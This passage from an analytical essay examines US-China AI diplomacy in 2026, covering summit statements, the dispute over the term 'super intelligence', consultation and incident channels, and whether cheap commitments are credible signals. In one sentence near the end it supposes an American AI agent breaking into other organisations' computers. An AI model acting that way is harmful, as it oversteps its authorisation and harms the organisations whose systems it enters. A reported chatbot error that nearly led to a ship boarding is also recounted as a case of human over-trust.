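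An earlier disagreement is a reason to be careful with one-sided accounts. In September the White House said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's English text still used "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In November the official Chinese account used "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's remarks. The name is unimportant, but it is one of the few parts of the summits that outsiders can check, and the two governments handled it differently.

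A near miss in spring 2026 shows how little "human involvement" might require. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, recounts a CNN story that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. American aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and saw it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment on the story.

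The incident supports human control, since a person stopped the operation. But people had been involved from the beginning, and they had believed the chatbot. The troops could have boarded the ship without breaking the rule that Bessent described.

The record since 2024 looks weak by both tests, cost and whether a rival could check:

| Step | What it cost | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
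| Consultation channels, May 2026 | Officials' time | Whether officials meet |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Officials' time | Whether officials meet and what they share |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little until a country has to admit an accident | Whether it gets a warning about accidents it learns of elsewhere |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Perhaps some speed in combat | Almost nothing |

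### How each side reads the other

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. After the Washington summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

Washington has tended to see such proposals as bids for influence. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published an AI plan in which it promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

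An organisation in Shanghai would carry instalment costs, because somebody would have to pay for its staff and offices every year. But China would have reason to pay whether it wanted to restrain AI or to write rules that suited its companies, so observers could not tell from the spending which it wanted. Giving the organisation the power to inspect Chinese data centres would be a more informative signal.

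Chinese commentators contrast American offers to talk with American trade policy. In October 2026 China Economic Net, a state-run site, welcomed the new dialogue but warned that technology and trade barriers would leave less room for cooperation. The United States then tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. After returning from the summit, Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was offering to discuss accidents while trying to beat China in AI.

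Beijing may also overestimate Washington's control over American companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If that view is common, Beijing might mistake a voluntary promise by American companies, such as the White House Accord, for government policy, and treat one company's breach as Washington's.

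### Do cheap statements help or mislead?

Statements that take little effort to make can be useful when both sides already want much the same thing. In Schelling's story of the two parachutists, an idle remark about the highest hill was enough for them to work out where to meet. The 2024 statement may have worked the same way for nuclear launch, by giving both governments a simple line that neither had a strong reason to cross. It also gives each side something definite to complain about if it finds evidence of a breach.

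Talks can lead to better signals later. Patell and Guest see diplomacy as the place where governments arrange commitments that require greater sacrifice and find out whether the other side believes them. Regular meetings also help officials a little in noticing when a rival's aims are changing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to keep relations stable while relying less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

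The opposite danger is that a government thinks it has a bargain when it does not. If Washington believes that China accepted a rule on military AI in Shenzhen, and Beijing believes that Xi only expressed a general principle, Americans will see the first international incident caused by a Chinese autonomous weapon as a broken promise. American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet anti-satellite tests in the 1970s. Summit statements may also make the race seem under control, although none of them limits training or automated research. A government that wants to race can also use talks to delay demands for a real limit.

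The two governments could easily reduce the first danger by publishing a single agreed text in both languages. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A shared text would let each side know what the other had promised, though it would not prove that either side meant it.

The incident channel could produce credible signals if the two countries use it honestly. A government that reported a serious accident would embarrass itself, and might also reveal what its models can do or prompt its rival to demand new safeguards, so a government that cared only about winning would be tempted to keep quiet. Each can partly check the other's honesty, because some accidents become public anyway. If Beijing learned from the news that an American AI agent had broken into other organisations' computers, it could check whether Washington had sent a warning first.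 But Huxiu points out that the two sides have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. Until they do, either could explain its silence by saying the accident was not serious enough.
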